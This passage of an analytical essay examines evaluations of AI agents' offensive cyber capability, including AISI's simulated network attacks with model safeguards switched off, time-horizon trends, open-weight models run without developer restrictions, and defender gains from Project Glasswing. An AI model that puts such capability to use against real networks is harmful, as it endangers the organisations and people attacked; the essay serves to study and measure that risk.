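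Twelve successes in twelve attempts are consistent with a true success rate between about 74% and 100% on this network. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

The conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off the safeguards that restrict help with hacking in the public versions. The network had automated protection but no security staff or AI system to respond. One Windows protection was off because it did not work well in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest security updates. A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, although they had no login details. The result is therefore better evidence about moving through a network than about breaking into one from outside.

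Other conditions made the test harder or less typical. The models had no internet access. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud services or real users, so there were fewer ways in but also less to search. AISI set a narrow goal, control of one part of the network, so the test didn't cover what an attacker would do next.

Thesis9 points out that AISI took five months to design, build and secure the network. Some news reports contrasted those five months with the fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes, but they are not a measure of how long a human attacker would need. According to Zorz, AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker, and it thinks a person steering the agent could improve the results. The test shows that these models can succeed without an expert, but it does not rule out that an expert would help.

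In other tests, models still fail many tasks. Irregular, a company that tests models' security skills, worked with OpenAI on a set of 226 challenges based on real systems. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of them, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. An expert working with the model might solve some of the remaining 140, but the test gives no evidence of how many.

Safeguards would matter less to attackers who use open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two leading open models performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. AISI cautions that this gap doesn't predict whether open models will match the large jumps that closed models made from April 2026. If open models do match them, attackers will be able to run capable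 agents without the developer's restrictions or monitoring.

OpenAI's "Critical" risk threshold for cybersecurity is also mainly about automation. A model meets it if it can, without human intervention, develop working exploits for previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems. A model also meets it if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. Neither condition covers a model that makes human experts much better attackers but can't work alone.

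### How long a task agents can finish

Researchers also measure automation by task length. They time people on a range of tasks, have a model attempt the same tasks, and estimate how its success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, or 80% of the time in stricter versions. A three-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person three hours, though the model may finish them much sooner.

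*extending cyber task horizons* (2025) gives the best models of mid-2025 a horizon of only six minutes on offensive security tasks, with a doubling time of about five months. The human task times behind these figures were weak, because many were estimated with AI assistance instead of measured with professionals. A later study by Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, involved ten professional security experts. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex succeeded half the time on tasks that take experts about three hours, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The firm estimates that the horizon has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024.

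The six-minute and three-hour figures are not points on one trend, because most of the difference between them probably comes from the tasks, the human times and how much computing the models could use. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February 2026, about eight months after the earlier measurement. With a doubling time of five months, six minutes would have grown to only about 18 minutes in that period.

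In November 2025, AISI estimated from its own tasks that models' time horizon was doubling every eight months, or growing 2.8-fold a year. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, or 5.9-fold a year. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* adds that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, the February estimate was for 80% reliability, with models limited to 2.5 million tokens per task. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million, about 29 times as many, so estimates made under that limit can miss much of what a model can do with more tokens.

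A horizon also depends on whom the researchers time. If the gap METR found between contractors and maintainers applied here, a task that takes a newcomer three hours would take an insider 10 to 36 minutes. Newcomers are the better comparison for attackers, who usually face code they didn't write.

These measures help in comparing the two routes because the human time includes time spent understanding the program. An agent that finishes a three-hour task alone has replaced that work along with everything else. But three hours is short compared with the jobs of Votipka's reverse engineers, some of which took weeks. AISI estimates that an expert would need about 20 hours for The Last Ones, its earlier simulated attack on a company network. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts. Agents have since gone further, but researchers have few tasks this long and can often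 only estimate how long they would take a person.

### What defenders gain

A test of attacks alone can overstate the danger, because defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws first. Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access programme for Mythos Preview, offers some evidence of this. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compared the publicly disclosed vulnerabilities of 13 large US organisations in the project with those of 267 Chinese firms, which could not get the model.

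The Glasswing firms' disclosures rose by about 120%, or 36 more per firm each month, relative to the Chinese firms. The rise was only about 40% relative to 26 large firms outside China, and one of the two statistical tests could not rule out no effect. That comparison covers only the first two months, ending in May 2026, because some of the 26 firms may have gained access in June. The size of the effect is uncertain, but both comparisons show an increase.

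More disclosures could also have helped attackers, who learn about flaws from public reports, but Mosk found no sign of this. Attackers exploited as many of the Glasswing firms' vulnerabilities as before, and the share exploited within a month fell by about two thirds, from 1.4%. The unchanged number is more useful than the fall in the share, because if disclosures rise by 120% and the number exploited stays the same, the share automatically falls by 55%.

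However, outsiders did not have Mythos Preview during this period, so the study shows what happens when defenders have the stronger model. It provides little evidence about what happens once both sides have it. Mosk also could not observe whether users installed the fixes.

Human work may limit defenders more than attackers. The firms in the study fixed reported flaws as quickly as before, but the data cover only flaws that became public. Anthropic said its partners had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities within a month, most of them not yet disclosed, while the rise in disclosures is about 470 a month. Defenders have to repair a flaw without breaking the program, which usually requires understanding the surrounding code. Faster human understanding could therefore help defenders more than attackers, although the study did not test this.

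### The model's own understanding

Someone who thinks understanding is the main route can reply that agents succeed because the model itself understands code. AISI's test gives this some support, because the Astra models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and combined what they learned across systems. This resembles the focused experimentation that Votipka and colleagues saw in expert reverse engineers.

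The Glasswing data provide similar evidence. Mosk separated flaws that an automatic test can confirm, such as those that cause a crash, from flaws that require knowing how the software is meant to behave, such as missing permission checks. The flaw in the analyst's file-sharing program resembles the second kind. Relative to the Chinese firms, disclosures of flaws that require this knowledge rose by about 105%, compared with 128% for those that a test can confirm, a difference well within the margin of error. So the gains were not confined to flaws that an automatic test can confirm.

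This doesn't prove that the understanding came from the model. The firms' own security teams worked with it. Reports about the same firms from outside researchers, who had no access to the model, also roughly tripled. Flaws explicitly credited in the data to the firms' own teams make up only about a third of the rise.

The argument also becomes circular if success is the only evidence of understanding, because an agent may succeed by trying many things quickly. A fluent explanation is not enough evidence of understanding either, as the weaker agents in Doria and colleagues' test showed. To test the claim, researchers have to score what a model states about a program separately from whether its attack works, as they would with people.

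If the reply is right, attacks still depend on understanding, but there is much less reason to measure that understanding in people. In the example with the 30 percentage points, suppose every analyst with AI hands it the whole task and learns nothing about the program. Human understanding then accounts for none of the gain, even if the model's understanding accounts for all of it.

For automated attacks, researchers would learn more from testing the model's explanations, as Doria and colleagues did, than from measuring people. Measuring people is still useful for learning whether they can check an agent's work or help when it gets stuck. That requires comparing an agent alone with the same agent working with an expert. Yu and colleagues made such a comparison, but they ran the AI alone only once, so their trial can't show how much the people added.
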